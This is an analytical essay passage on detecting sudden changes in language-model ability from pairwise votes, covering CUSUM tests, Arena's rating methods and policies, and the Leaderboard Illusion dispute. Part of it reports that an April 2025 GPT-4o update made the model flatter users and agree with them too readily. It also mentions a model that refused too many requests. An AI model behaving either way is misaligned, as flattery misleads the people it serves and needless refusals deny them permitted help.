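This argument covers changes that could involve any or all of the competitors. A CUSUM on a single model needs only that model's results. With 30 models paired at random, 126 comparisons involving that model correspond to about 1,900 on the whole board, and that total grows in proportion to n, not n².

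Li and colleagues tested their method on simulated records with two or three changes. In each record, the weakest competitor had a 10% chance of beating the strongest, which means the abilities spanned about 380 points. The rival method repeatedly splits randomly chosen stretches of the record. The errors below are averages over 100 runs, each measured by its worst-dated change:

| Competitors | Comparisons between changes | Error, Li and colleagues | Right number of changes | Error, rival | Right number, rival |
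|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 9 | 100% | 15 | 100% |
| 20 | 800 | 9 | 100% | 241 | 40% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 13 | 100% | 112 | 79% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 12 | 100% | 412 | 57% |

These results are impressive, but the changes were very large. The first reversed the entire ranking of 20 competitors, which moved the average competitor by about 200 points. When Li and colleagues instead shuffled the abilities of a random half of the competitors at each change, the method found the right number of changes in only 67 of 100 runs and too few in 27. Its average error was 363 comparisons, up from 24 when all the abilities were shuffled.

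A single model's upgrade is a much smaller change than any of these. If one of 20 models gains 100 points, κ² is roughly a hundredth of its value in the reversal. By the condition above, the same kind of guarantee could require changes to be about a hundred times further apart, with 80,000 comparisons between them instead of 800.

The real-data example covers 24 NBA teams from 1980 to 2016, and the method found seven changes. In the most striking one, the Chicago Bulls fell from first place before 1998 to last place after it, a drop of about 370 points. Li and colleagues connect this drop with Michael Jordan's retirement that year, and they match other segments to well-known teams and players.

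In *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, Han and Lee (2024) extended the approach by splitting each ability into a part explained by known characteristics (covariates) and a remainder. They also replaced the tuned penalty with a rule from information theory, which selects the division that gives the shortest description of the record, counting both the fitted abilities and the results they fail to predict.

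In simulations without covariates, Han and Lee's method found the right number of changes in 96% to 100% of runs, compared with 69% to 93% for the earlier method. With five covariates, which only the new method could use, it found the right number in 96% to 98% of runs, compared with 60% to 95% for the earlier method. Han and Lee suggest that the earlier method did worse because its penalty is hard to tune on short segments.

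Han and Lee found nine changes in the same basketball seasons, using average salary, three-point shooting and rebounds as covariates. They too matched the changes to famous events, including Jordan's first retirement. The rival method that Li and colleagues tested had found only four changes. The matches are weak evidence for any of the three answers, because nobody knows the true number and almost any season has a famous event.

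Segmenting the whole board is also an inefficient way to find one upgraded model, because each new segment requires re-estimating every model's ability. On a board of 30 models with 100,000 comparisons, Han and Lee's rule would add a segment for a 100-point jump by one model only after that model had taken part in about 3,000 more comparisons. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) reduces the number of quantities to estimate by sorting competitors into groups and penalising both the number of groups and the number of changes in them. This method is better suited to long-term changes in the grouping than to one model's sudden gain.

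None of these segmentation methods detects changes as comparisons come in. Li and colleagues leave that for future work, along with choosing pairings to find changes faster.

### Watching hundreds of models

Suppose an operator monitors 300 models, each with a false-alarm interval of 10,000 comparisons. After each model completes 10,000 comparisons, the operator will have seen about 300 false alarms. To reduce this to about one, the operator would have to raise each model's false-alarm interval to three million comparisons.

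| Jump (points) | Delay, one model | Delay, 300 models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,250 | 4,540 |
| 100 | 126 | 269 |

The delay for a 100-point jump only doubles, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of models. Sharing the votes among the models is a larger problem. With 300 models and random pairing, each model takes part in one of every 150 comparisons, so the whole board needs about 40,000 comparisons for one model to get 269. An operator can shorten the wait by giving more comparisons to any model whose sum has started to climb.

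The sums for different models are not independent, because one model's win is another's loss. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) derives a lower bound on the average time to the first false alarm when several CUSUMs share the same alarm level. The bound holds however the streams are correlated, so an operator can choose an alarm level that limits false alarms without knowing how the models' results depend on each other.

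### Choosing opponents

Lopsided pairings make detection slower, just as they slow an Elo rating. For a model that improves from 1000 to 1100, with one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons, the delays are:

| Opponents' ability | Win rate before | Win rate after | Delay (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 91% | 95% | 368 |
| 800 | 76% | 85% | 187 |
| 1000 | 50% | 64% | 126 |
| 1050 | 43% | 57% | 122 |
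| 1200 | 24% | 36% | 137 |

The best opponents for detecting a jump are halfway between the model's old ability and its new one, but opponents equal to its old ability are almost as good. For detecting an improvement, somewhat stronger opponents are better than ones weaker by the same amount, because the improved model moves closer to the stronger opponents and further from the weaker ones. The strongest model on a leaderboard has no stronger opponents, so an improvement in it is harder to detect than the same improvement in a model ranked just below it.

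If the old version is still available, it is usually the best opponent for the new one. Testing against it requires no estimate of the earlier win rate, because two identical versions should each win about half of their decisive comparisons. A single planned test needs about 77 direct comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 100-point gain, with a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing both versions against a third model instead takes about 307 comparisons in total, because both win rates have to be estimated and both estimates are noisy.

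When the old version already has thousands of results against steady opponents, only the new version needs testing, so a direct test between the two loses most of its saving in comparisons. The direct test is still safer because it doesn't assume that voters, questions and opponents have stayed the same since those results were collected. But similar versions will probably tie often, so the number of votes needed could be well above 77.

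The old version is available if the model has open weights or the provider still serves a dated snapshot of it. After a silent change, the old version may be gone. An operator can prepare by saving the model's answers to a fixed set of questions and later asking judges to compare them with fresh answers to the same questions.

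## How language-model arenas rate new and changed models

The time it takes for a jump in a model's ability to show in its arena rating depends on how fast the model collects votes and which votes the operator counts. The best-known arena opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. It later became a company, LMArena, which renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026, according to *Chatbot Arena Explained*, a guide on the marketing blog messengerbot.app.

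### From online Elo to a Bradley-Terry fit

The arena started with ordinary Elo ratings. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces code from the arena's notebook that sets K to 4. With that K, a rating needed 400 comparisons to move 90% of the way to its new level after a jump in the model's ability.

The operators thought the ratings varied too much. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that they tried to tune K, then settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and running Elo on each. This steadied the scores, but a vote from May was now as likely to come last as one from November, so the ratings stopped giving recent votes more weight even before the arena stopped using Elo.

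In December 2023 LMSYS replaced Elo with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the arena's recorded results. Its first reason was that the arena holds every result in one place, so it does not need a rule that can update ratings separately around the world, as chess does. Its second was that most models on the arena had openly published weights, so LMSYS did not expect their performance to change. It acknowledged that companies can change hosted models without notice, and said it tried to pin specific versions where possible.

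The Bradley-Terry fit also produced narrower margins of error. LMSYS had been using the spread of Elo ratings across random orderings of the votes as its confidence interval, and concluded that it was too wide. With K = 4, that spread is about 37 points either way, however many votes there are. For GPT-4-Turbo, which then had 7,007 votes, the usual formula for the fit gives a margin of about 8 points.

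RedTeam Arena, a related project, kept online updates and uses them to rate models, players and target phrases together, according to Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. They warn that the online score, like any Elo rating, never settles on a fixed value.

When LMSYS switched to Bradley-Terry ratings, which assume that a model's ability is constant, it also gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 separate entries to better satisfy that assumption. It had been counting them as one model, although the GPT-4 service had moved from the March version to the June version on 27 June. The March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152.

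LMSYS was not sure that the model had got worse. The arena's users or their questions might have changed around July, and the March version had never been compared with models added later. LMSYS put the March version back on the arena, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well. GPT-3.5's rating had moved by only 6 points with the same change of version.

### From entry to first score

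Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* currently requires a model on the leaderboard to have open weights or be available through a public service or API (an interface that lets other software use the model). A provider that publicly commits to a general release within two weeks can also launch a model on Arena.

Arena does not let a provider pause or stop testing of a public model once it begins. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the visitor casts it before seeing the models' names, and the site draws two new models after each vote. Every pair must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of pairs must consist of two public models.

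Under Arena's policy, a public model's chance of being selected is "typically uniform", with adjustments. Until at least April 2026, the policy gave extra sampling of new and leading models as an example of an adjustment. That version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let the provider choose a system prompt. The October version contains neither passage.

Some votes come from people who did not ask for a comparison. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and since 12 May it has counted the resulting votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena filters out repeated prompts, questions meant to reveal a model's identity, and votes from people with anomalous voting patterns. In July 2025 the filter for repeated prompts removed about 10% of votes.

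Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the remaining votes, old and new, with extra terms that correct for the style of the answers. Some comparisons interrupt a chat with a single model. For these, the fit also corrects for a bias toward the answer on the left and a bias toward models from the company whose model wrote the earlier answers.

Since July 2025, LMArena has given less weight to votes from frequent comparisons so that heavily sampled models don't dominate the fit. It has released its ranking code, which computes the margins of error with a formula instead of bootstrapping.

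A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before Arena lists it. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 22 points at 1,000 votes, and published margins follow the formula closely. In Arena's text table from mid-November 2026, the margin was 10 points for a model with 4,273 votes and 5 points for one with 20,779. In another Arena table with fewer votes per model, it was 25 points at 605 votes and 15 points at 1,843.

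The leaderboard also shows a rank spread, the best and worst ranks a model could have given the intervals around the scores. Arena calculates a model's best rank by counting only the rivals whose whole interval lies above its own. A model with few votes has a wide interval, so its rank spread can be wide even if its score is high.

### How fast the votes arrive

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on its text board. The vote total on 11 April was 5,781,909, according to messengerbot.app. The increase averages about 15,400 votes a day, but this includes some older votes from one-model chats that Arena added later.

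These votes are spread unevenly. The table below combines listing dates from the changelog with vote counts from mid-November. The averages are slightly higher than the true daily rates, because each model already had some votes when Arena listed it.

| Model | Listed on the text board | Votes by mid-November | Votes per day since listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 2 September | 62,675 | 850 |
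| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 30 September | 20,779 | 450 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 25 September | 15,793 | 310 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 2 September | 20,511 | 280 |

The rate at which a single model receives votes also changes. Gemini 4 Argon averaged about 450 votes a day until mid-November, then about 920 a day over the following week. At that higher rate it took part in about 6% of all votes, the share it would get if the arena sampled uniformly from only 34 models. Most of the 427 models on the leaderboard must therefore receive few or no new votes.

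A model that receives 280 to 850 votes a day collects its first 1,000 in one to four days. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Arena added the model to its web-development board after two days and to its text board after eight. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the text board three days after the launch date given in Reuters's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

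Gemini 4 Argon appeared on 30 September, the day Google announced it, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). A model can have a score on launch day if it collected votes before its release, either anonymously or through an early launch on Arena.

### A jump under a new name

A model with a new name has no old votes to dilute its score. If its predecessor's rating is already precise, the new model needs about (972/J)² votes for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference, where J is the jump in rating points. That is about 94 votes for a 100-point jump, 380 for a 50-point jump and 2,360 for a 20-point jump.

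Detecting the two larger jumps takes fewer votes than Arena's minimum of 1,000, so they will usually be clear in the first published score, after one to four days of voting. A 20-point jump takes about three to eight days to become clear. If the model received enough votes before its release, its first score can show any of these jumps on launch day.

### A change behind an existing name

Suppose a provider silently swaps in a stronger model behind an entry with about 20,500 votes, as many as Claude Fable 5.1 had in mid-November. The entry's published margin is about 5 points. With equal weights for all votes, its score takes this long to rise by those 5 points:

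| Jump (points) | New votes needed | Days at 850 votes a day | Days at 280 votes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,800 | 8 | 24 |
| 50 | 2,300 | 3 | 8 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1 | 4 |

A 5-point rise is a twentieth of a 100-point jump. It takes another 20,500 votes, or 24 to 73 days, for half of any jump to show. For Claude Opus 4.6 (High), which had 84,375 votes in the same table, it would take three to ten months at the same voting rates.

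A CUSUM test on the individual votes would be much faster. If every vote had a winner and the test were set to give one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons, it would detect the 100-point jump in about 4 to 11 hours and the 20-point jump in about 1.5 to 4.5 days.

Arena's weights complicate this calculation because they depend on how often two models are compared, not on when the votes were cast. Suppose a model has 1,000 comparisons with each of 30 opponents before it improves, and 100 with each of ten new models afterward. The new votes are 3% of its record. But if the weights give each pair of models equal influence, those votes have 25% of the weight, and a 100-point jump in ability raises the score by about 25 points instead of 3.

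If the improved model kept meeting the same 30 opponents, the new votes would again have only 3% of the weight. A silent change therefore shows up in the rating sooner when many new models are joining the leaderboard, so the weights are an unreliable substitute for a rule that favours recent votes.

### Version names, restarts and retirement

Arena gives separate entries to the versions it knows about. The November board lists "ChatGPT-4o Latest" with the date 26 March 2025 in its name. A provider can point a "latest" alias at successive versions, so the date shows which one the score belongs to. In March 2026 Arena did the same for an image model, Grok Imagine, adding a date to the older version's name and giving the plain name to the newer version.

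A model can also have separate entries for different ways of running it. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B appears twice on the text board, at two levels of numerical precision. In September 2025 Arena separately listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 that ran on another company's servers.

Arena can also restart an existing model's ratings. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards (code, images, documents and search) using only votes from 1 July onward. The model had been on three of those boards since 10 June. Arena gave no reason in the changelog, but excluding earlier votes is the right method for a model that has changed on a known date.

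Arena may retire a model, and so stop sampling it for new votes, when its provider withdraws it, when a newer version in the same series exists, or when several providers offer cheaper and better models. The old votes still help estimate the ratings of the models it was compared with. The provider may keep changing a retired model, but no new votes will reflect the changes.

A retired version's rating can last for years. More than three years after the switch between GPT-4's March and June versions, Arena still ranks the March version 307th and the June version 318th, the same order as in 2023.

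### Checking for drift

Neither Arena's policy nor its changelog describes a routine test for changes in a listed model over time. Arena has the dated individual votes needed for such a test, but outsiders must rely mostly on published scores. Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards, with the publication date of each score.

*Arena AI Model ELO History*, an independent tracker, downloads these scores every day to look for models that got worse after launch. It draws one curve for each company, following whichever flagship model has the highest rating. Since Arena's scores include all the old votes, a real decline shows up as a much smaller dip in the curve. According to the tracker's notes, Arena tests models through their APIs, so a change that affects only a company's own chat app doesn't affect the scores.

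Vote counts allow a better check. If a score changes by c points while a model's record grows from n votes to n + m, the new votes alone imply a rating that differs from the old score by about

c × (n + m)/m

Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 1522 to 1520 in a week when its vote count grew from 20,779 to 27,193. The new votes alone imply a rating about 8 points below the old one. That difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, before allowing for rounding in the published scores, so the fall is not good evidence that the model got worse.

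If Argon's ability had not changed, its score would usually have moved by only about a point that week, because the two scores share most of their votes. The published margin of 5 points is therefore too wide for judging the weekly change. With 6,400 new votes, the weekly check has a good chance of detecting a change of 15 to 20 points in ability, although Arena's vote weights and rounding make the check approximate. It is much more sensitive than waiting for the score to move outside its published margin.

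### The Leaderboard Illusion

Even a correctly separated new entry can misleadingly suggest a jump in ability if the provider chose the model for its arena score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of two million comparisons that covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site and submitted their own private models to see what a provider could gain from several attempts.

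Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private models in a single month before releasing Llama 4. The arena showed these models to voters under anonymous labels, and Meta did not have to publish all the scores. They argue that a provider who tests many versions and publishes only the best score gets an inflated rating.

The size of this effect depends on how many votes each version receives. If 27 equally good versions each get 1,000 votes, luck will make the highest score about 22 points too high on average. An error that large could be mistaken for a 20-point jump in ability, but not a 100-point one. If the chosen version then gets 2,000 more votes, added to its original 1,000, the expected error falls to about 7 points.

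In its reply, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. The simple calculation gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate is plausible. Arena also objected that a claimed gain of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily.

Two submissions of the same model received scores of 1069 and 1054. Arena pointed out that their margins of error, about 27 and 20 points, overlapped. The 15-point difference could easily be due to chance, but it shows how much a provider could gain by keeping only the higher score.

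Singh and colleagues also found that the highest daily sampling rate for models from OpenAI or Google reached 34%, ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. If a model appears a tenth as often, a jump in its ability takes ten times as many days to show in its rating. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve users' experience.

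The disagreement over open models' share of the data is mostly about which models count as open. Arena criticised a claim that the share was only 8.8% and put it at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

More arena data can also help a provider train a model to win votes. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of arena data in training from 0 to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by a language model. Arena reasonably objected that the test cannot measure how much the model would gain with human voters.

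Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that the arena had removed without notice, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models. The two groups must overlap, because together they exceed the total of 243 models. Of the 205, 64% had open weights or were fully open-source. Singh and colleagues argue that such removals can break the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. One difficulty is that a retired model is never compared directly with models added later, so its rating relative to theirs depends on opponents they have in common.

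Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which submits models to the arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. According to the reply, Arena helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as it helped test for OpenAI or xAI.

### What the arena changed afterwards

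LMSYS (2024) published the arena's first policy in March of that year. It limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. Private testing of unreleased models was also common. LMArena reported in 2025 that it had run more than 300 such tests, along with more than 400 tests of public models.

In its reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. The rule it adopted in September 2025 is broader but less exact. Under this rule, Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has "enough" fresh votes. Readers should be cautious about a small jump in a score with this label.

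Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended. It did not adopt their proposals to publish every private score or to cap the number of private versions a provider can test at once (they suggested three). LMArena's September 2025 policy allowed providers to test several versions and withdraw them, and the October 2026 policy still does.

Singh and colleagues also wanted the arena to return to a sampling method from its own research paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024). They describe this method as favouring pairs of models with few votes and uncertain results. It would give a new model more votes when its rating is least certain, but would help little if a model changed without announcement after collecting many votes.

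A provider that launches a model early on Arena must also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The policy does not require providers to report changes they make to a model after its release.

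## When a rating and an ability do not move together

The detection delays above apply if a model's win rate changes only when its ability does. Opponents, prompts and voters change too, and any of these changes can move a rating while the model stays the same. A real jump in ability can also leave the rating almost unchanged if voters can't see the improvement or few prompts test it.

### A changed field of opponents

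If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, new opponents add noise to a rating but don't shift it, because the fit accounts for each opponent's strength. In practice, results can also depend on which models are paired. Suppose the field has two halves with the same rating, and a model wins 64% of its comparisons against the first half and 50% against the second. If it meets both equally often, its lead over the field is about 49 points. If the operator then retires the second half, a fit to the new votes alone would give a lead of 100 points.

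Singh and colleagues simulated how retiring a model can reorder a leaderboard. Four models took part in 2,000 comparisons, during which the prompts shifted from one type of task to another. When one model dropped out before the shift, the final ranking differed from the one produced when all four stayed. But the simulated change in skill was extreme. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and only 20% on the second, a swing of more than 600 points. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how large the distortion usually is.

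In a second simulation, with seven models, the ranking was correct when every pair met, but four models were in the wrong place when only some pairs met. When two models are compared through a chain of shared opponents, the estimated gap between their ratings accumulates the error of every link. With 400 comparisons per link, the standard error is about 17 points for one link and about 35 for a chain of four.

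The zero point of the scale can also move. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena fixed the score of one open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. If that model's estimated strength falls by 5 points through bad luck, every other score rises by 5. This shift is recognisable because all the other scores move by the same amount.

### A changed mix of prompts and voters

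An arena rating is an average over whichever people vote and whatever questions they ask. If a model is 100 points stronger in French than in other languages, and the French share of votes grows from 10% to 30%, its rating on the new votes rises by about 20 points.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages to fit separate ratings for each language family. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in these separate rankings, and one of them, Grok-4, came last for the Afro-Asiatic languages. On Arena's live board in May 2026, the top 50 models spanned only 50 points, so a shift of ten places there can correspond to a change of about ten points.

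Part of the variation in ratings between languages must be noise, because Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two comparisons for each of 52 models. Ratings from randomly chosen groups of votes were much less spread out, which suggests that language has a real effect, provided the random groups were equally small.

Their larger claim, that the overall ranking is "largely misleading", is less convincing. They point out that opposite votes on the same pair of models cancel out 72% of the decisive votes. But if one model wins 64% of the decisive votes against another, 72% of the votes between them cancel out, and the stronger model still has a real lead of 100 points. They also give the top model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, which is rated 50 points lower, but the rating formula gives 57% for that gap.

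They also report that five rankings together "cover" 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covers 21%. A vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it well enough. Two exactly opposite rankings with large gaps could cover nearly every vote, so high coverage is weak evidence that voters fall into five coherent groups.

### Answer style

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the arena's Bradley-Terry fit:

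P(A beats B) = σ((R_A − R_B)/s + Σ γ × z)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, scaled for comparison, and γ is that feature's fitted weight. The features were length, headers, bold text and lists, of which length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

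*What Wins a Vote?* gives effect sizes for the French arena, based on 127,092 decisive votes on 116 models. The first two columns below show what happened to a model's odds of winning when its answer exceeded the opponent's by one standard deviation more on a given feature. The last column converts the odds into points:

| Feature | Change in odds | Equivalent in points |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 27 |
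| Bold text | +11.0% | 18 |
| Length | +8.3% | 14 |
| Headers | +6.8% | 11 |

If these associations are causal, a provider could gain nearly 20 points by asking for more bold text in the system prompt, and the rise would look like a small jump in ability. The associations may not be causal, because the study only observed votes, and formatting, length and quality tend to go together.

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places. The adjusted rankings did not agree better with external benchmarks, so the adjustment can't be assumed to reveal true ability. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. If a model starts to reason more carefully and its answers get longer, the adjustment may hide part of the real improvement by attributing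 it to length.

Style-adjusted scores have been the default view on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). A jump in the default score is therefore less likely to come from length or formatting, though other aspects of style may still affect it. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models wrote more expressively. *What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This helps readers interpret jumps, because a rise that appears only in the raw score probably comes from a change in style.

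### The order of votes in Elo

Elo ratings depend on the order of results even when the models' abilities never change. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated three models with constant abilities and reshuffled the results. With K = 16, the strongest model had a rating of 1651 under one order and an average rating of 1585 over 100 orders. The 66-point difference was the largest of the twelve in their table, which averaged about 27 points.

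These order effects are the same as Elo's standing noise. For three models whose ratings sum to a constant, the noise formula gives each rating a standard deviation of √(sK/3), or about 30 points at K = 16. The spread across the 100 orders was also about 30 points.

Boubdir and colleagues also concluded that Elo can break transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In two of their four scenarios, ratings with K = 1 put the weaker of two nearly equal models ahead, even after averaging over 100 orderings of the comparisons. But lag is the likelier explanation, because the simulated win rates fit a single scale perfectly and the time constant at K = 1 is about 695 comparisons. The ratings all started at 1400 and had not finished moving apart.

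### A few influential votes

The order of votes doesn't affect a pooled fit like Arena's, but some votes influence it more than others. Huang and colleagues found that deleting two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th.

An unexpected loss has the most influence on a model's rating. If a model has n comparisons, mostly against near equals, deleting a loss in a comparison it had probability p of winning raises its rating by about 4s × p/n points. With 5,000 comparisons and p = 0.95, that is 0.13 points. Two such deletions raise the rating by about a quarter of a point, so the two GPT-4 versions must have been practically tied. Reversing a 20-point lead this way would take about 150 deletions.

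Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was also enough to change the top-rated basketball team. MT-bench, which uses 80 designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the questions and the judges, but a larger gap between the leading models could also explain it, since MT-bench had only six models and they found that close scores are easier to reverse.

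Careless votes have a more predictable effect. If 10% of votes are random, a true lead of 100 points shrinks to about 90. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Judges and prompts that can't separate strong answers

A judge who can't tell which of two answers is better also has to guess. Suppose judges recognise the better answer in a share d of comparisons and flip a coin in the rest. Then

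observed win rate = ½ + d × (true win rate − ½)

For the 100-point jump in the running example, with one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons, this gives:

| Share judged correctly, d | Observed win rate | Apparent jump (points) | CUSUM delay (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 100 | 126 |
| 50% | 57% | 49 | 370 |
| 20% | 52.8% | 19 | 1,290 |
| 10% | 51.4% | 10 | 2,730 |

More votes make the estimate of the jump more precise, but the estimate stays too small. If voters who can't decide declare a tie instead of guessing, the operator can fit only the decisive votes. The win rate among those is still 64%, so the rating eventually reflects the whole jump. Huang and colleagues write that Chatbot Arena counts a tie as both a win and a loss, which shrinks the apparent jump as much as guessing does.

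*Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, tested judges with deliberately flawed answers and found a bias in how they rated factual errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* found a similar limit in language-model judges, whose preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Such judges could miss a jump in a model's factual accuracy but react to a change in its tone.

Easy prompts have the same effect as weak judges. If both models answer a question perfectly, even an expert can compare the answers only on style. Huang and colleagues note that poetry requests and film recommendations are among the common topics on Chatbot Arena, and suggest filtering out prompts that don't distinguish between models.

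Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes a small, cheap model that reached the top of the leaderboard, although nobody would have expected its peak ability to place it near the top three. Its answers had a distinctive style with lists and line breaks, and its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused too many requests. The prompts that let a weaker model rate highly can also keep a stronger model's rating from reflecting an improvement.

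### A large gain in a narrow skill

Improving a skill barely changes a model's rating if few prompts need that skill, even with perfect judges. Suppose 2% of prompts ask for translation into a rare language. An update takes the model from losing nearly all of these comparisons to winning nearly all of them, while it continues to win half of all the others.

Before: 0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 0% = 49%

After: 0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 100% = 51%

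The overall win rate rises by 2 percentage points, and the rating rises by about 14 points. On a board with only these translation prompts, going from 5% wins to 95% would raise the rating by more than 1,000 points.

Near an even match, the general rule is

rise in rating ≈ 4s × share of prompts × rise in win rate on those prompts

The same 14-point gain could come from a 2-percentage-point increase in win rate on every prompt, and the overall rating doesn't distinguish the two cases. If the update also makes the model lose every comparison on another 4% of prompts, where it used to win half, the rating doesn't change.

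A CUSUM on all votes, with one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons, would need about 1,900 comparisons to detect the 14-point rise. An operator who tracks translation prompts separately can simply raise an alarm after two wins in a row. If the model won 2% of translation comparisons before the update and 98% after it, the alarm would come after about two translation prompts, or roughly 100 comparisons on all topics. False alarms would occur about once in 127,000 comparisons.

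Tracking a skill separately works only if the operator has thought of it in advance and can sort prompts by it. Arena publishes ratings for some broad categories, such as hard prompts, but an unexpected or dangerous skill may be too narrow to have its own category.

### Results that don't fit one scale

An update can also help a model against some opponents and hurt it against others. If its win rate rises from 50% to 64% against half the field and falls to 36% against the other half, it still wins 50% overall and its rating stays the same. The votes and the calculation are correct, but one number per model cannot represent this kind of change.

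Tang and colleagues found signs of cycles in arena votes, but these hardly affected predictions. Cycles may matter more in automated tests, where a language model often judges every competitor against the same fixed baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that these judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The ranking then depends on which baseline the tester picks. A model could therefore appear to jump in ability against one baseline and show no change against another.

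Comparing all the models with one another and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings gave rankings that were more robust and closer to human judgments. An operator can also compare a model's win rate against each opponent before and after a given date to find a change that does not show up in an average, though each pair then has far fewer votes.

### Recorded changes in deployed models

The change in GPT-4 between March and June 2023, described earlier, is an early case in which both versions have arena scores. LMSYS did not separate the votes for the two versions until December, more than five months after the switch, and could not tell whether the June version's rating was lower because of the model or because the users or questions had changed.

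OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clearer example of a change that pleased users without making the model better. The update, which reached ChatGPT by 25 April, made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users complained publicly within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

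OpenAI said the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Arena voters might have liked it too, so a rating could have risen. Arena's ChatGPT-4o entry, dated 26 March 2025, has no separate score for the April version.

Anthropic has described two later episodes in detail. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that serve its Claude models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes made in 2026 to its programming tool Claude Code and two related products. LeadDev, a trade publication, gives the starting dates of the 2026 changes, and gu-log (2026), a personal site that quotes Anthropic's post, gives the dates of the first two fixes.

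| Episode | Cause | Start | Fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude, 2025 | A faulty setting corrupted some output | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude, 2025 | A compiler bug sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for the first model | 9 or 10 |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
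| Claude Code, 2026 | A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code, 2026 | A new instruction capped text between tool calls at 25 words | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

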